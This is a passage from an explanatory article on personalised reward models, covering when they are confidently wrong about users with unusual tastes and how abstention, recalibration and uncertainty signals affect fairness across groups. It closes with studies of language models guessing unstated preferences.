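Jones and colleagues tested five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In a task about hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group started below 50% and dropped further as coverage, the share of cases the system answers, fell. On three datasets the worst group's results were mixed. On the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. None of these tasks involves preferences. Several personalised reward models score below 50% for simulated minorities, but nobody has reported whether their margins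 have the required shape.

Selective accuracy measures only the cases where the system guesses, so lower selective accuracy does not necessarily leave the minority worse off. In the bell-curve example, the outcome depends heavily on what the system does when it declines to guess.

| What the system does when the margin is smaller than 1 | Majority choices it gets right | Minority choices it gets right |
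|---|---|---|
| Guesses anyway | 78% | 33% |
| Picks at random | 69% | 40% |
| Asks, and gets a reliable answer | 96% | 72% |

Letting the system ask when it is unsure narrows the gap between the majority and the minority from 45 points to 25, even though the gap in selective accuracy (accuracy on the choices it does guess) widens to 70. The remaining 25-point gap comes from confident mistakes, which affect 28% of the minority's choices and 4% of the majority's.

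### Why a compressed model can be confidently wrong

A low-rank model calculates its margin entirely inside its shared axes. Write a person's true taste as Vw + ρ, where Vw is the part the axes can express and ρ is the residual. If Δ is the difference between two answers' embeddings, then

true difference in reward = ΔᵀVw + Δᵀρ

Suppose a preference model accounts only for length, and Ingrid is comparing a long, flattering answer with a shorter one that gives the counter-argument. She gives the long answer 2 points for its length and the short one 4 points for the counter-argument. The model calculates a 2-point margin for the long answer and predicts with 88% confidence that she will choose it. Her true preference favours the short answer by 2 points, so she chooses that one 88% of the time. The model would calculate the same margin for someone who cares only about length, so no threshold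 on the margin could separate the two people.

Some designs fail more safely than others. In the 200-user example, a single axis with signed weights predicts 50% for every choice the ten humour-lovers make, so the system would correctly abstain every time. With LoRe and one column, the system often would not abstain. If one answer is 2 points better for brevity and the other is 2 points better for humour, LoRe gives an 86% probability that a humour-lover will choose the brief one.

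### Could a system recognise an off-axis user?

Since the margin won't reveal an off-axis user, the system needs some other signal. One candidate is uncertainty about the person's weights. Lee and colleagues measure this in Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), a low-rank method that represents each user as a bell curve in a space of preferences instead of a single point. An encoder network turns each of the user's comparisons into a bell curve of its own, and VRF combines them:

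1/σ_u² = Σ 1/σ_i²

Here σ_i² is the variance for comparison i, and σ_u² is the variance for the user. If every comparison has a variance of 1, the user's variance is 0.25 after four comparisons and 0.05 after 20. It shrinks with each new comparison, whether or not the comparisons agree or fit the shared axes. The encoder can partly offset this by giving some comparisons larger variances. In Lee and colleagues' PRISM examples, someone with three comparisons had an uncertainty of 0.75, and someone with ten comparisons spread over five styles had 0.56. But being off-axis is different from having little data or varied tastes, and an off-axis user with a long history could have a very low uncertainty.

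Distance from every prototype seems more promising. VRF calculates the distance from each user to K shared bases, which work much like prototypes, and turns the distances into weights:

w_k = exp(−d_k/τ_d) / Σ exp(−d_j/τ_d)

Here d_k is the squared distance to base k, and τ_d sets how sharply the weights favour the nearest base. The weights depend only on the differences between these squared distances. If τ_d is 1, a user at squared distances of 1 and 2 from two bases gets weights of 73% and 27%, and so does a user at 11 and 12. VRF therefore calculates distances that might reveal an off-axis user, but the weight formula discards their overall size.

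A developer could keep that number, but it would be an imperfect warning. Training penalises VRF for placing users far from the bases, so an off-axis user may end up near one anyway. A user halfway between two bases is also some distance from both, even though a mixture of the two may describe that person perfectly.

The third signal is poor fit on the person's first comparisons. Suppose the model gives each of ten predictions a probability of 88% and five or more turn out wrong. If the probabilities were correct and the comparisons independent, this would happen to about one user in 270. The check has to use comparisons that were not used to fit the person's weights, because fitting to them would hide some of the errors. It also needs confident predictions. If the model gives each prediction only 62%, five or more errors in ten will happen nearly a third of the time by chance.

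Checking for poor fit would identify the ten humour-lovers under LoRe. It would also flag Bea, who taps at random, but probably not Ingrid, because the model gets 80% of her test comparisons right. It still makes sense to decline to predict Bea's preferences, but not to ask her many more questions.

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these three signals can identify the off-axis users of a reward model. Lee and colleagues come closest. They sorted new PRISM users into three groups by uncertainty, and VRF predicted choices better than the other methods in every group, including the most uncertain one. However, they did not let VRF abstain or check who was in the most uncertain group.

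They also found that VRF's predicted probabilities were closer to actual frequencies, on average, than those of a single shared reward model. On PRISM, the typical gap fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7, although it rose slightly in one of two tests on Reddit summaries. Good average calibration can still hide poor calibration for a minority of users. If a model gives every prediction a probability of 75%, and is right 80% of the time for nine tenths of users and 30% of the time for the rest, its overall calibration is perfect.

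### Who bears the burden?

When a system abstains more often for some people than for others, those people get a different service. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine this under United Kingdom law in *Unequal Uncertainty*, using loan applications and predictions of reoffending. If a lender hides uncertain predictions from its staff, some applicants get a quick, AI-assisted decision, while others wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer. Groups with sparse or noisy data will tend to be among those who wait. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the same threshold applies to everyone.

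With "selective friction", which they consider legally safer, staff always see the prediction, with a warning if it is uncertain. It is unclear whether this leads to better decisions. They cite evidence that most lenders who overrule an algorithm do no better than chance or favour people who are already advantaged. A chatbot could similarly give its best guess and say that it is a guess. The warning might work better there, since the person reading it knows the right answer.

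When a preference system declines to guess, the burden on the person is mostly extra questions. In the bell-curve example, the system would question the minority in 64% of cases and the majority in 55%. It would still make confident mistakes about the minority far more often, and this larger problem would remain even if the developer made the system question both groups equally often.

Abstention can treat groups equally. *Knowing When to Defer* reports that abstention at 80% coverage was fair across levels of student ability. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found that predictions of a number, such as a rating, can also get worse for a minority as coverage falls. They prove that every subgroup will benefit from abstention if the model's features meet certain conditions, including one on the calibration of the predicted value and its variance.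 But *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers usually check fairness only for coarse groups. Such checks could miss a small group with a rare taste.

Setting a separate threshold for each group has limited benefit. To give the minority in the example the same 45% coverage as the majority, the developer would lower the minority's threshold to about 0.83, and selective accuracy for the minority would be 23%. No threshold would raise that accuracy above 33%.

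Recalibrating the probabilities within each group is more useful. The developer checks how often predictions at each level of confidence are right for that group, and replaces the model's probability with the observed rate. If predictions made with 98% confidence are right only 15% of the time, the probability becomes 15%, and the system predicts the other answer. If the observed rate is close to 50%, the system abstains. This method needs group labels that match people's tastes, both when calibrating and when making predictions. It also needs roughly 340 independent comparisons for each level of confidence to measure an accuracy of about 33% to within five points.

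Jones and colleagues used group labels only in training, with a minimax objective that brought the groups' accuracies closer together. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst-off group too, at close to the rate expected if abstentions ignored group membership.

Calibrating for each person would avoid group labels altogether. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, do this to create extra training data. Their method starts with a low-rank reward model and a large pool of responses that nobody has rated:

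1. It scores the responses in each user's own labelled comparisons, and estimates how likely a response with a given score is to be one the user chose.
2. It scores responses from the unrated pool for that user.
3. It labels a response "preferred" if the estimated probability is above a threshold, such as 0.8, and "rejected" if it is below 0.2. Otherwise it abstains.
4. It retrains the reward model on the real comparisons and the new labels, then repeats the process.

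If a person's choices bear no relation to the model's scores, the estimate in step 1 should stay near 50% and the method should mostly abstain, which is what an off-axis user needs. However, step 1 uses comparisons that the reward model was trained on and may have overfitted, so its estimates may be too confident for the people whose preferences the model predicts worst.

PerSPL had the highest average accuracy in all its main tests, including 82.0% on real chatbot comparisons from 38 active users, against 79.8% for LoRe. Abstention contributed little to this, since effectively switching it off lowered accuracy by 0.19 points in simulations based on human ratings of responses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining may favour easy or well-calibrated cases, and that they have not yet measured coverage, or the accuracy of the new labels, for subgroups. The small average effect therefore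 does not show how often the method abstains for people with unusual tastes, or whether the labels it gives them are right.

### Filling in preferences that nobody stated

A language model may guess when it should not, even when it is given someone's preferences in writing. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Wang gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions about them, some of which could not be answered from the lists. For example, if all we know is that someone ranks four items in the order A, B, C, D, we can't tell whether they would rather have A and D or B and C.

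The models did much worse on the unanswerable questions than on matched answerable ones, and in several settings almost never identified the answer as unknown. When comparing sets of items, they nearly always chose the set that contained the best item, even when it held only that item and the other set had 20. They rarely labelled this as an assumption. Letting them write programs did not help with these comparisons, because the programs contained the same assumption.

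Adding "there is not enough information to decide" to the possible answers helped on some tasks, but it led one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose that option even when the answer was available. Newer models have replaced all four models tested, so the exact error rates may be out of date. The experiment also used explicit rankings, which are much tidier than anything a chatbot learns from conversation.

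Dey and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversation. When a preference was doubtful, their eight models picked a suitable reply from a list 82% of the time (guessing would score 50%), but wrote a suitable reply themselves only 37% of the time. In 59% of the replies they wrote, they mainly acted on the old preference. They followed the right approach on 95% of turns when told which one to take, so the difficulty lay in deciding to ask or check, not in doing it. None of five simpler fixes, such as adding instructions or worked examples to the prompt, helped consistently. Training the models on people's preferred approaches worked better, closing about a third of the gap in how acceptable their replies were for unfamiliar users and conversational styles.
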